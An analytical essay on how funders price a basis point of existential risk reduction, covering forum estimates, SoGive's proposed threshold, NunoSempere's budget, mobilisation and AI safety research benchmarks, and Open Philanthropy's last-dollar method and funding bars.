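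| At what price does the money do as much good as in global health? | $3.5 billion (Khorton), $70 billion and up (NunoSempere) |
| What should a funder with a limited budget accept? | $50 million (Stein-Perlman), $34–340 million (Kiely), $154 million (Skade), $100 million to $1 billion (Zhang), $1 billion (Habryka) |

NunoSempere places Open Philanthropy's $20 billion, which puzzled Zhang because it was so far above his own figures, with the comparisons to global health.

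Using the wrong row is expensive. A movement with $50 billion would buy 14 basis points at $3.5 billion each, or 325 at $154 million each if enough projects were available at that price. A comparison with global health wouldn't reveal the waste, because every purchase at either price would do at least as much good as global health work.

Zhang doubted that the questions could have different answers. In economics, he argued, people keep buying something until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to them, so a movement that values the world at $200 trillion should keep spending until a basis point costs $20 billion. Another member replied that this describes a buyer who can afford to continue that far. A movement with $50 billion has to buy the cheapest basis points and stop when the money runs out, however highly it values the world. The reply seems right to me, though governments might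 come closer to being able to spend that much than any charitable donor.

### SoGive's threshold

SoGive tried to turn these answers into a standard in July 2023. Ericson, who wrote *Thresholds 1* for the charity, had already used the value of the lives at stake to calculate prices from £4 billion to £2.5 × 10^55 per basis point. The higher figure exceeds all the money in the world, so it can't help a donor choose, because nearly any effective project would cost less.

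Few charities publish their own estimates, and Ericson expected those to be biased, so Ericson collected prices from eight people, most of them from Zhang's thread. Ericson sorted the prices into three columns, with medians of $100 million for a highly cost-effective project, $1 billion for a middling one and $5.17 billion as an upper bound. Ericson then converted the middle figure into pounds and proposed £750 million per basis point as a tentative "SoGive Longtermist Gold Standard". If every available project cost more than that, a donor could keep the money until a better one appeared.

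The eight estimates are of different quantities, so it makes little sense to take their median. The middle column includes Open Philanthropy's $20 billion and NunoSempere's $16 trillion or more, which were both comparisons with global health. Five people in the thread, Stein-Perlman, Kiely, Skade, Zhang and Habryka, gave answers about a limited budget. The median of those is Skade's $154 million, or about £115 million, less than a sixth of the proposed standard.

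The $1 billion comes from Habryka's gut estimate and from Zhang's third tier, at which Zhang leaned against funding, so "gold standard" is an odd name for it. The upper bound has weaker support. Only four people had given a figure for it, and nobody in the thread proposed anything close to $5.17 billion, which is the midpoint between Kiely's $340 million and Zhang's $10 billion.

The proposed standard also fails Ericson's test, because nearly every project meets it. A basis point costs $69 million under the logarithmic model, assuming 2,000 people in the field and a forty-year career, and $88 million under Hassan's corrected model. Both are less than a tenth of $1 billion.

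Ericson guessed that the forum's answers were so much lower than SoGive's calculations because people had reduced their figures to allow for uncertainty. Ericson later suggested, in reply to a comment, that people had in mind what they could buy with current budgets, which I think is the better explanation. A movement with far more money could accept a higher cost per basis point, but a basis point would still be worth the same.

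A reader asked what SoGive's standard was for. If it was for comparing existential risk with global health, the reader argued, SoGive should use the price it already uses for global health, which gives £4 billion per basis point when counting only people now alive. Choosing among projects that reduce existential risk would need no threshold, because SoGive could fund the best one first and continue down the list until the money ran out. A threshold would help only in deciding whether to give now or later, and for that SoGive would first need estimates of what real projects achieve. The reader suggested funding the best few per cent in one year and using their cost-effectiveness as the next year's threshold.

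Ericson replied that some donors keep a separate budget for each cause and need a way to tell whether this year's projects are worth spending the whole budget on. A threshold could serve that purpose, but £750 million is still too high for it. Another commenter preferred to start from the least effective grants that Open Philanthropy was making and estimate how much risk they removed, much as evaluators of global health charities compare new projects with GiveWell's best ones. This is harder than collecting opinions, since somebody has to model the grants, but the result would at least depend on what money can buy.

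Ericson wrote that the estimates were "not robust enough to make the most important decisions we face" and recommended a proper survey of funders, charities and experts. He also suggested applying the threshold to whole categories of projects, such as work on AI risk in Europe, because an estimate for one project would be falsely precise. Zhang's 2022 warning is quoted in full directly above the table of prices.

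### One million dollars per basis point

The lowest price in the discussion of SoGive's post was $1 million per basis point of this century's risk. The commenter who gave it thought that the next few years might decide humanity's future, and that work on slowing down AI was "woefully neglected" and could easily reduce risk at that price. The figure is a thousandth of the proposed standard and a fiftieth of Stein-Perlman's price.

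The commenter gave no calculation, but elsewhere in the discussion put the chance of avoiding catastrophe from advanced AI at about 10% by default. At a starting risk of 90%, one basis point is a relative cut of about 0.011%. Someone who puts AI risk at 10% and expects the same relative cut for the same money would pay $9 million per basis point. That is still cheap, so the low price depends mostly on how much a campaign to slow AI can achieve, and the commenter supported that only with a list of examples. The price also can't stay at $1 million for long, because $1 billion would then remove ten percentage points, which is all of the AI risk on Ord's estimate.

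The same commenter pointed out that an early catastrophe would make global health work less valuable. GiveWell treats a saved life as about 40 extra years, but if everyone will die in five years, saving a child now gains only five. The commenter concluded that charities would have to save lives for £625 instead of £5,000 to be as cost-effective as before. By the same argument, if the catastrophe is nearly certain without further work, £5,000 buys an eighth as much in global health. A donor who cares only about people now alive should then be willing to pay up to eight times as much to prevent extinction, or £32 billion for a basis point instead of £4 billion.

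## Deriving a funding threshold from budgets, limits and the research field

SoGive also commissioned NunoSempere to work out a threshold without relying on a poll. He wrote the piece a few years before publishing it in July 2026, and some of its inputs date from then. He derives three prices for a basis point: one from the money available to reduce existential risk, one from the most humanity could spend on the problem, and one from what AI safety research has cost and achieved so far.

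He settled on thresholds because the better methods are impractical. A randomised trial would need several copies of the world, and Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among everyone who contributed to it, would need even more. Scoring projects on a checklist is feasible, but a project with twice the score isn't twice as valuable. Evaluators could, with effort, directly estimate how much risk a project removes, but he warns that they may end up distrusting their own numbers. A threshold is easier to use because it only has to identify projects that are clearly good enough or clearly too expensive.

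He had first hoped to use the Long-Term Future Fund as the bar. He dropped the idea because the fund's returns diminish steeply, its value varies a lot from year to year, and it spends only about an hour on each grant, so SoGive could probably find better ones by spending longer. He also saw a general problem with copying other funders. If two funders like the same project best, each may wait for the other to pay for it.

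### The price implied by the whole budget

NunoSempere put the money available at $3 billion to $15 billion. Open Philanthropy had about $10 billion when he wrote, not all of it for existential risk, and other funders might add to the total. He guessed that the risk over roughly the next hundred years was 7% to 30%, or 700 to 3,000 basis points. It would be a good outcome, he argues, if the community spent everything it had and brought the risk to zero, so a funder should be willing to pay at least

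**money available ÷ total risk in basis points**

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two ranges are $6.7 billion and 14.5%, which gives $4.6 million per basis point. His simulation draws values at random from both ranges and gives a mean of $5.4 million, with results from $1.5 million to $13.2 million.

This is a floor because a funder with a lower limit could never spend all the money. Suppose a funder with $6.7 billion refused to pay more than $1 million per basis point. Spending it all would remove at least 6,700 basis points, or 67 percentage points of risk, but there are only 14.5 percentage points to remove. The argument holds whatever projects exist, provided the money can't go to another cause. NunoSempere therefore advises funders to eagerly accept anything cheaper than about $5.4 million per basis point.

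The right limit could still be far above the floor. If all the money could remove only a tenth of the risk, each basis point would cost an average of $46 million, and a funder who would pay no more than $5.4 million per basis point would leave most of the money unspent.

The floor also rises in proportion to the money available, so a figure from several years ago is probably out of date. This table shows the floor for a range of budgets, including some much larger than his.

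| Money available | If the risk is 7% | If the risk is 15% | If the risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $4.3 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| $15 billion | $21 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| $50 billion | $71 million | $33 million | $17 million |
| $100 billion | $143 million | $67 million | $33 million |

The $50 billion is a forum member's 2021 estimate for the whole movement, and not all of it was for existential risk. The total for 2026 is uncertain, and a single donor could change it a lot. If one new donor added $20 billion to the middle of NunoSempere's range, the floor would rise from $4.6 million to about $18 million. Anyone who applies his $5.4 million today should first update the budget behind it.

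### The most the world could pay

The highest price comes from the largest sum humanity could plausibly spend. World output is about $100 trillion a year, so devoting all of it to stopping an approaching asteroid for ten years would cost $1,000 trillion. NunoSempere doubts that people would coordinate nearly as well against AI, pandemics or nuclear war, which are less obvious threats. For those he imagines a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, pays each of them $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and lowers the risk from 100% to zero.

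The middle of those ranges is 32 million people at $63,000 a year for 16 years. That comes to about $32 trillion, or 2% of world output each year. Dividing it by 10,000 gives $3.2 billion per basis point. His simulation gives a range of $400 million to $23 billion, and he recommends refusing any project that costs more than about $3 billion per basis point. He sees failure as a sign of gross inefficiency or of Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff persuades someone to hand over money.

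Most serious proposals should fall within the limit, but some published assumptions exceed it. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, which estimates the cost of each year of life saved for people alive today, assumes that spending $1 billion a year for a century would lower extinction risk from 1% to 0.99%. That is $100 billion for one basis point, about thirty times the limit.

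At $4,000 a life, the limit equals the price above which a donor who cares only about people now alive should give to global health instead. This is a coincidence, since wages and headcounts are unrelated to the price of malaria treatment, but it makes the limit easier to defend.

NunoSempere acknowledges that a limit on what humanity would pay doesn't necessarily bind a small group of donors, who may coordinate more closely or care more about the distant future. He keeps the limit because a project that costs more than this could not solve the problem even if everyone contributed. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a project that is supposed to grow, but a weaker reason to reject a one-off project, such as a single laboratory upgrade.

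The limit also depends on the assumption that the risk starts at 100%. If the same $32 trillion removed a 15% risk, each basis point would cost $21 billion. The world would presumably pay less to remove a 15% risk, though, and if it paid 15% as much, the price would return to $3.2 billion. The limit therefore assumes that willingness to pay is proportional to the risk.

### What AI safety research has cost so far

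Between the floor and the limit, NunoSempere wanted a real project that could absorb more money, much as GiveWell compares charities with cash transfers to poor households. He chose technical AI safety research, and in particular funding talented students through a programme like MATS. If a proposed project does worse than this, a donor might as well fund the research. He calculates its price from what the whole field has spent and achieved:

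**cost per basis point = people × cost per year × years worked ÷ basis points removed**

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 300 | 10,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Average career so far | 3 years | 7 years |
| Risk removed so far | 0.01% | 2% |

The middle values of the first three ranges give a total cost of about $810 million. That is about $4 million per basis point if the money removed 2 percentage points of risk, or $810 million per basis point if it removed 0.01 percentage points. When all the inputs vary, the simulation gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point.

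SoGive's editors questioned all four inputs. They suspected that the field had removed more risk than he assumed, with fewer people, a higher cost per person and a much shorter average career. Of these changes, only the higher cost per person would make a basis point more expensive. If the risk removed and the cost per person both doubled, while the headcount and the average career both halved, the cost of a basis point would fall by three quarters.

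Their doubt about the headcount has not held up. The field probably has 2,000 to 3,000 people in 2026, slightly more than the middle of NunoSempere's range, about 1,700. Hassan's figure of 15,000 accumulated researcher-years is also nearly twice the 7,900 implied by the middle of NunoSempere's ranges, and using it would nearly double the price.

The price depends most on how much risk has been removed so far, which is a guess with no supporting data. If the lower bound of 0.01% and the other inputs stay the same, an upper bound of 0.5% on the risk removed would raise the price, measured by the expected effect per dollar, from $7.4 million to about $26 million. An upper bound of 5% would lower it to about $3 million.

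### One model, three prices

The $7.4 million figure is one of three prices that the same simulation supports. The table shows how each threshold changes with the method used to summarise the results.

| Threshold | One over the mean effect per dollar | Median cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | $3.5 million | $4.2 million | $5.4 million |
| AI safety research | $7.4 million | $26.7 million | $94 billion |
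| World mobilisation | $1.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion |

NunoSempere quotes the mean cost for the budget and the median for the mobilisation. Choosing the mean or the median makes little difference to the budget, but it changes the price for research by a factor of more than 12,000. In the last column the thresholds are in the wrong order, because the research benchmark is 14 times the price at which a funder should refuse.

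A funder should compare grants by their mean effect per dollar, not their mean cost per basis point. For example, a $100 million grant might have an even chance of removing either 10 basis points of risk or a hundredth of one. Its cost per basis point is then either $10 million or $10 billion, with a mean of about $5 billion. Another $100 million grant is certain to remove one basis point, so it looks fifty times cheaper by mean cost. But the uncertain grant removes about five basis points in expectation, so a funder who wants to reduce risk as much as possible should choose it.

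The mean cost would be the right summary for someone who had promised to buy a fixed number of basis points at any price. Funders have a fixed budget, and if the research turns out to be nearly useless, the most they can lose is the grant. They can use the median to tell whether the cost is more likely than not to be below a given price, but it doesn't reflect how much the research achieves in the best cases.

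The $94 billion mean also depends on how close to zero the risk removed happened to get in the simulation. NunoSempere's other results are very close to those from treating each input range as a 90% interval and using a beta distribution, which is confined between 0 and 1, for the risk removed. That distribution gives a 5% chance that the field removed less than 0.01%, a 1% chance that it removed less than 0.001%, and a 0.2% chance that it removed less than 0.0001%. Each tenfold drop in the risk removed makes a basis point ten times as expensive but is only a fifth as likely, so it adds about twice as much to the mean as the drop before it, and the mean is therefore infinite.

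Changing the curve but keeping the same 90% interval confirms this. If the risk removed follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean cost falls from $94 billion to about $390 million. The median cost rises from $26.7 million to $58 million, and the price implied by the mean effect rises only from $7.4 million to $8.4 million. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* reports that such changes altered its own mean cost by only a factor of about two. The effect is much larger here because NunoSempere's range extends so close to zero.

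The mean effect also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the optimistic cases. The research achieves less than the mean in roughly three-quarters of the simulated cases, so a funder who uses $7.4 million must accept that the research will probably achieve less than estimated.

Both sides of a comparison also need to use the same summary statistic. Suppose a charity runs a programme identical to the benchmark and reports its median cost, $26.7 million per basis point. A funder who compared that with a $7.4 million bar would wrongly reject the charity as more than three times too expensive.

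For a project within AI safety, it is better to skip prices and compare the project directly with the benchmark. If a new fellowship trains twice as many equally good researchers as MATS for the same money, it is twice as cost-effective whether the field has removed 0.01% or 2% of the risk. The comparison then depends on the quality of the trainees, which an evaluator can investigate, and is unaffected by the 200-fold uncertainty about how much risk the field has removed.

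### Past averages and possible harm

The benchmark is an average over everything the field has done. If returns are logarithmic and the field grew from one person to 2,000, the average effect is 7.6 times the marginal effect, and the $7.4 million figure rises to about $56 million. NunoSempere argues that MATS is probably at least as cost-effective as the field's average, since it selects strong people and gives them good mentors. To cancel this correction, MATS would have to be more than seven times as cost-effective as the field's marginal work.

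Without the correction, the thresholds also conflict with each other. At a 15% risk, the budget floor passes $7.4 million per basis point once the community has $11 billion, which is within NunoSempere's own range. The community could then pay the research price to remove every basis point of risk and have money left over. That is implausible, because the price would rise long before the risk reached zero. With a benchmark of $56 million per basis point, the floor would not pass the benchmark until the community had $84 billion.

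NunoSempere acknowledges that the field may have made matters worse. The rationality community, the circle around LessWrong, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thinks their success attracted less scrupulous imitators. He still counts only the field's positive effects, because he considers technical research relatively harmless.

He offers three responses for a donor who finds this unsatisfactory. The donor could fund only work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, which studies how a model works internally, though he admits that such work can still draw attention to AI's power. The donor could also accept some chance that the grant does harm, or decide that AI already gets so much attention that a little more won't matter.

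The last response is reasonable for future grants, but leaving out the past harms makes sense only if their cause has gone away, because the benchmark uses the field's past benefits as evidence of what the next grant will do. Under Hassan's way of weighting the two cases, a 25% chance that the field raised risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it doubles the price to about $15 million, and a 40% chance raises it to $37 million.

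Possible harm is another reason to calculate with basis points per dollar instead of cost per basis point. As a project's effect falls towards zero, its cost per basis point rises without limit, and if the effect is negative, the cost per basis point is negative too. Averaging such costs can make a harmful project look cheap. Averaging basis points per dollar avoids this, and the models that compare AI risk with other causes include the chance of harm in this way.

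Applying the thresholds to other people's estimates also requires checking the conversion to basis points. Rethink Priorities' default project removes 0.6 percentage points of risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. That is 60 basis points, so each costs $133 million to $333 million, not the $1.6 million to $4 million that NunoSempere gives. The error makes the project look cheaper than the $5.4 million per basis point that a funder should eagerly accept, when it is actually more expensive than the research benchmark at either the $7.4 million or the $26.7 million price.

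### Estimates by donors and grantmakers since 2025

Few people have published the estimates a donor would need to use these thresholds. In September 2025, Trazzi asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* for public analyses of AI safety charities, such as how much giving $10 million to an organisation would reduce extinction risk by 2035. People who replied mentioned NunoSempere's models from 2021 and little else.

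Some grantmakers make such estimates privately. A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, told Trazzi that Longview uses them to find the best opportunities for the marginal donor. Austin, who works at the funding platform Manifund, thought large grantmakers had little incentive to publish theirs, because they get funded either way and criticising organisations is uncomfortable in a field where everyone knows each other.

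Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and used to work at GiveWell, gave other reasons. AI safety changes so fast that estimates soon go out of date. For example, a research topic can fall out of fashion in a few years, and an election can ruin an organisation that works with one party. GiveWell can rely on slower evidence, such as a study she recalled taking eight years from start to publication. She also thought that fewer small and medium-sized donors would act on the results, and that comparing AI safety with GiveWell's charities raises hard philosophical questions, such as how much future people count.

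Manifund has since published one analysis, by Austin and Marcus Abramovitch, of the cost-effectiveness of YouTubers who cover AI safety. Austin said in April 2026 that Manifund wasn't preparing any others. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes a broader attempt to estimate the value of marginal donations to AI safety nonprofits. Its author spent about 20 hours on it, found more than 50 organisations to consider, and couldn't evaluate them all in one go.

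Other donors explain their choices mainly in words. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, MichaelDickens (2025) explains which causes he considers most important, then briefly reviews organisations. He had told Trazzi that cost-effectiveness estimates in AI safety were underrated, even though the inputs are largely invented and readers would disagree about them. He gave an example of his own, a rough model comparing animal advocacy with a benchmark that tests AI systems' treatment of animals. Someone familiar with the benchmark replied that it had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what the model assumed. If an estimate of a finished project's cost can be off by a factor of ten, the estimated effects deserve even more suspicion.

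*Introducing Impact List* describes a recent website that ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the expected good their donations have done. The site divides donations into 28 causes and gives each a cost per life saved. For extinction risks, the main input is the cost of changing the probability of an event by one in a million. The site combines this with the share of people affected, the yearly change in their welfare, and when the effect starts and ends. Users can change any of these inputs and share the resulting ranking.

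Language models do most of the research by synthesising existing analyses, and the site's creator reviews some of it by hand. On the default inputs, AI existential risk is the most cost-effective cause. The creator acknowledges that the site doesn't distinguish average from marginal effects or account for whether somebody else would have paid. The creator also thinks getting people to trust the estimates will be harder than producing them.

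A commenter from ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, put the site's price for AI safety at $1.2 million per microdoom. That is $120 million per basis point, about 16 times the research benchmark based on the mean effect and more than four times the one based on the median. It is only about $150 per expected life saved, counting only people now alive.

The commenter also quoted the site's reasoning about ALLFED's own field. It starts from a Rethink Priorities researcher's estimate, made in 15 to 20 hours, that a pilot project to scale up food production in a nuclear winter would cost $260 million per basis point. The site then assumes that an ordinary donation to a group like ALLFED does a third as much good per dollar, which raises the cost to $780 million. It also assumes that strong work elsewhere in the category does half as much good per dollar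 as such a donation, which raises the cost to $1.56 billion.

The commenter objected to both multipliers, arguing that ALLFED has received so little money that its next dollar should do more than the pilot, not less. At $1.56 billion, the wider category slightly exceeds the $1.5 billion mobilisation limit based on the mean effect, so a funder using that limit would reject it. Without the factor of three, it would cost $520 million and fall within the limit.

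## How large funders set and revise their bars

A funder with a large endowment can refuse a good grant today and keep the money for a better one in ten years. Its bar, the cost-effectiveness below which it turns down grants, therefore depends on grants that nobody has proposed yet. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has approached this by estimating the value of its "last dollar", the least effective dollar it will ever give away. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst there, explained the method in a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*.

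### The last-dollar method

If returns diminish, a funder that takes the best projects first does the least good with the last dollar it spends. Giving away one more dollar today leaves one less at the end, so what the funder really gives up is that last, least effective grant. It should pay now for anything better and hold on to the rest of its money. Working this out takes three steps:

1. List the projects you expect to see this year and in every later year, with their costs and effects.
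2. Rank them all by effect per dollar, whatever their year, and go down the list until the money runs out.
3. Take the last project you could afford as the bar, and refuse anything worse today.

Suppose a funder has $250 million and expects nine projects over three years, each costing $50 million. The table shows how many basis points of risk each would remove.

| Year | Best project | Next best | Weakest |
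|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The money covers five projects, and the best five remove 6, 5, 4.5, 4 and 3 basis points. The last of these costs $16.7 million per basis point, which becomes the bar. In year 1 the funder pays for the best project and rejects the next one, which costs $25 million per basis point, although the funder still has $200 million. If it funded that project, it would have to drop the project that removes 3 basis points in year 2.

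The bar can rise without any project getting better or worse. If the funder's investments lose $100 million, it can afford only three projects, the last dollar costs $11.1 million per basis point, and the best project of year 1 no longer qualifies. If the funder keeps its $250 million but another donor goes bankrupt, leaving two projects that would remove 5 and 3.5 basis points without money, the bar rises to $12.5 million per basis point. (A higher bar means a lower maximum price.)

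Money that a funder holds back also earns a return. A dollar invested for t years at a return r grows to (1 + r)^t dollars, so

**bar today = effect per dollar of the last grant × (1 + r)^t**

If a funder earns 5% a year on its investments, a grant made today has to do 2.65 times as much good per dollar as the last grant it makes in 20 years' time. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that it expected its global health bar to fall by about 4% a year, largely for this reason.

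The difficult step is listing projects that don't exist yet. Cotra said that her colleagues in global health could at least model future projects, because GiveWell had spent more than a decade mapping those that could absorb more money. They assumed that the funder's money grows by a fixed percentage each year, and that opportunities get worse by a different fixed percentage as other donors fund them and diseases become rarer. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to give away a constant fraction of the money every year.

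She didn't expect existential risk to follow such a smooth path. She expected good opportunities in AI to be most plentiful five to ten years before AI transforms the economy. Before that, there are few people to fund, and later events may undo their work. After that, there may be so much other money that each dollar matters less. If the Metaculus date of October 2032 for the first general AI system is about right, her window runs from roughly 2022 to 2027.

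### $200 trillion per world saved

Cotra's project aimed to find out whether work to protect the long-term future could absorb any sum of money, which is a more modest aim than setting a bar. Open Philanthropy divides its money between three "worldviews": helping people in the near term, helping animals in the near term, and protecting the long-term future. It knew that the first could absorb any sum, because GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, would not run out of recipients. Nobody knew whether the same was true of the third. If doubling the longtermist budget would achieve nothing more, there would be little reason to do it.

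She therefore looked for what she called the "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a large programme with roughly constant returns. AI was a poor candidate because the field was small and its work was mostly thinking, which is cheap. Biotechnology is expensive and already employs many people whom a funder could pay to work on the worst pathogens. Climate change would also have absorbed the money, but Open Philanthropy had found it much less cost-effective for protecting the long-term future.

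Under the programme she chose, the first vaccines or antiviral drugs would arrive a few weeks to a month after the discovery of a new pathogen, instead of several months to a year. The programme could pay for vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses, stockpiles of those vaccines, and tools to sequence a virus on the spot and predict which molecules would bind to it.

Cotra assumed that humanity would eventually develop this ability anyway, so the money would only bring it forward, for example from 2041 to 2040. In that case, the benefit is part of one year's risk from pathogens:

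**risk averted = years brought forward × biological risk per year × share of it that a fast response prevents**

The result was about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Cotra didn't give the inputs in the interview, so the ones here are illustrative. If biological risk is 3% a century, or about 3 basis points a year, a fast response that arrives a year early and prevents half of that year's risk removes 1.5 basis points. To match the estimate, it would have to cost $30 billion. If the risk is 0.1% a century, the same programme removes 0.05 basis points and would have to cost $1 billion.

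Cotra thought the price "quite good in some sort of cosmic sense", since it is less than two years of the world's output. It is very high for a foundation. At that price, the roughly $10 billion that Open Philanthropy had when NunoSempere wrote would remove half a basis point of risk. The price is also about six times the $3.2 billion per basis point at which he would refuse a project.

She offered it as a deliberately conservative figure, for a programme that could reliably absorb the money. The foundation would probably spread its spending over several areas, and she considered work on AI more cost-effective. The estimate didn't change how fast Open Philanthropy spent, because at the time it was short of suitable people and projects to fund.

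In the interview, Cotra described a new project to produce a more realistic estimate. It would imagine ten programmes, mostly on AI, each taking a tenth of the money, and would aim for a best guess instead of a cautious one. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the forum, Cotra (2021) said she was working out how much existential risk the last longtermist dollar would remove. She gave no figure for AI in the interview, so other people quoted the $20 billion figure.

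### Floor, ceiling or spending rule

Zhang couldn't reconcile the figure of $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction with what Open Philanthropy seemed to be funding. One member told him that it was a lower bound on what longtermist money could achieve, meaning that a basis point would cost no more than about $20 billion even if every better idea ran out.

Zhang asked what use a lower bound was. A lower bound on the cost-effectiveness of a funder's last dollar helps it refuse projects, but to accept them it needs to know the best that dollar could plausibly do. If the last dollar reduces risk at a cost of at most $20 billion per basis point, the funder can safely refuse a project that costs $30 billion per basis point. It can't safely accept one that costs $5 billion, because its last dollar might actually reduce risk at $500 million per basis point. Cotra's figure is therefore a ceiling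 on price, and people who treat every cheaper project as a bargain have misread it.

Another member pointed out that, in many models, a foundation with a limited budget should spend perhaps 3–5% of its endowment each year, however much the world is worth. Zhang accepted that the question was about the money the movement had. But he expected cost-effectiveness to fall fairly smoothly from projects that funders barely accept to those they barely reject, and the projects they barely reject seemed to him to cost far less than $20 billion per basis point, especially outside AI. He wondered whether grantmakers were about a hundred times less optimistic than he was about work on other risks.

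The disagreement makes sense if the last dollar was always more cost-effective than the $20 billion figure suggests. Cotra had estimated the cost of a programme that could absorb all the available money, while Zhang had in mind small grants, all of which Open Philanthropy could afford. These observations are compatible, but they leave a wide range of possible values for the actual bar.

The member who had called the figure a floor also claimed that it easily beat GiveWell's charities. Zhang checked this by dividing $200 trillion by 8 billion people, which gives $25,000 per life saved, counting only people now alive. That is about six times the $4,000 used earlier for GiveWell's top charities, though Zhang thought it might be slightly better than giving cash. The other member then narrowed the claim, saying that people who already think the long-term future matters greatly should believe that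 at least $10 billion could be spent on it very effectively.

### How Open Philanthropy raised its longtermist bar

In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founders had supported the FTX Foundation, which had quickly become a major funder of work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it now had to consider many projects that had lost their funding. Its capital had also shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, and the number of people seeking longtermist grants was still growing.

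These are the two changes in the worked example, and both raise the bar. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how much to raise the bar. It still made some urgent grants that seemed very likely to pass the higher bar, and it honoured its existing commitments. At that point it had no precise definition of the longtermist bar, only general guidance on which requests to fund generously, which to examine and which to reject.

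The pause lasted until about the end of the year. Karnofsky (2023), who was by then running Open Philanthropy's longtermist work, described in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* three things his team had done to replace the old guidance.

Grantmakers ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that funders associated with FTX had made. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They relied on rough estimates of impact and their own intuitions. They sometimes split a grant, so that the first $1 million for an organisation might rank far above the next $1 million.

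They worked out how much they could spend each year if the longtermist money were to last 20 to 50 years, assuming that 30–50% of the foundation's money would go to longtermist work.

They then divided the ranked grants into tiers and compared the total cost of funding every grant down to each tier. They agreed to fund everything in the top four tiers. They would fund a tier 5 grant under some conditions, for example if it took little time to investigate and the foundation could stop paying later without breaking an implied promise.

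About 40% of the dollars in Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants from those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have qualified under the new bar. He stressed that the other 45% had not been bad grants. He also expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many more good projects now lacked funding.

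These percentages don't show how much more a grant has to achieve. If a funder drops the least effective 45% of its spending, the effect of its last dollar rises by about 80% if returns are logarithmic, or about 25% if they diminish as slowly as Open Philanthropy assumed for GiveWell's charities. The real list also included former FTX projects, so this range is only an illustration. A ranking is enough to decide which grants to make with a given budget, but it doesn't show how many basis points of risk any grant removes.

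### Why the budget set the bar

Karnofsky wrote that the ideal method would estimate each grant's value per dollar, perhaps as a reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, and compare it with that of the least valuable grant the foundation would ever otherwise make. He had tried this "last-dollar" method and seen others try it, but none of the results had convinced him enough to overrule his more informal judgement. He thought a useful version would take much more time, which his staff could better spend on finding and assessing grants.

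Open Philanthropy first chose a sustainable rate of spending, then set its bar to match. Under the new guidance, spending could roughly double before the money would be on course to run out in about 20 years. Karnofsky assumed that opportunities would grow faster than capital for a few years and that the period after that was hard to predict. He also hoped that other funders would have arrived by the end of the 20 years.

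This approach avoids guessing at basis points, but its result depends on the length of the spending plan. He noted that planning for 20 years instead of 50 makes little difference to annual spending. At a 5% return, spending evenly over 50 years uses 5.5% of the starting sum each year, compared with 8% over 20 years and 13% over ten. The ten-year rate would suit a funder who expected general AI by early 2033 and thought that money would achieve little afterwards. The new guidance started at roughly half the 20-year rate, or 4%. Such a funder should therefore have spent about three times as fast as the guidance and accepted many grants that the new bar excluded.

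The bar also depends on how the foundation splits its money between worldviews. If the longtermist share rose from 30% to 50%, the budget would grow by two-thirds, and with logarithmic returns the last dollar would do 40% less good. Cotra described three ways to choose the shares:

- Give everything to the worldview that claims the most is at stake, which would be longtermism.
- Divide the money according to how plausible each worldview seems.
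- Use "fairness agreements", the deals that the worldviews would have struck before learning the facts about the world.

She illustrated the last of these with a world where the largest existential risk was a one-in-ten-million chance of an asteroid impact. Longtermists would have agreed in advance to give up most of their money in a world that safe, in exchange for more money in a dangerous one. She liked the idea but didn't want to rely on it heavily, because nobody knows what the parties should have expected beforehand. She favoured a mixture of all three.

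### The global health bar

In global health, by contrast, Open Philanthropy has published a number and explained how it got there. It compares everything to giving a dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year, which counts as "1x". It assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to a person with a hundredth of the income. GiveDirectly's recipients are roughly that poor, which puts cash transfers at about 100x.

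For health, Open Philanthropy counts disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or years of healthy life lost. If preventing one DALY is worth $50,000, a charity that does it for $50 scores 1,000x. The foundation has moved its bar several times, and in late 2021 it doubled the value it places on preventing a DALY.

| Period | Value of a healthy year | Bar | Highest price for a healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|
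| Before 2019 | $50,000 | 100x | $500 |
| From 2019 | $50,000 | about 1,000x | $50 |
| From late 2021 | $100,000 | about 1,000x | $100 |
| July 2022 | $100,000 | 1,100x to 1,200x | $83 to $91 |
| Later | $100,000 | just over 2,000x | about $50 |

Open Philanthropy first raised its bar when it stopped comparing new programmes with cash transfers and started comparing them with the best unfunded work at GiveWell's charities, which GiveWell rated about ten times as cost-effective as cash.

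Open Philanthropy's bar stayed at about 1,000x in 2021, but a change in units hid a cut of about 20%. Doubling the value of a healthy year had raised the estimated value of GiveWell's usual mix of health and income benefits by about 25%, so the old bar would have been roughly 1,300x in the new units. Open Philanthropy lowered the bar because more money was available and it expected funding for GiveWell's charities to be double its earlier forecast. It modelled the effect of the last dollar as proportional to total funding to the power −0.375, so doubling the funding reduces that effect by 23% (2^−0.375 ≈ 0.77).

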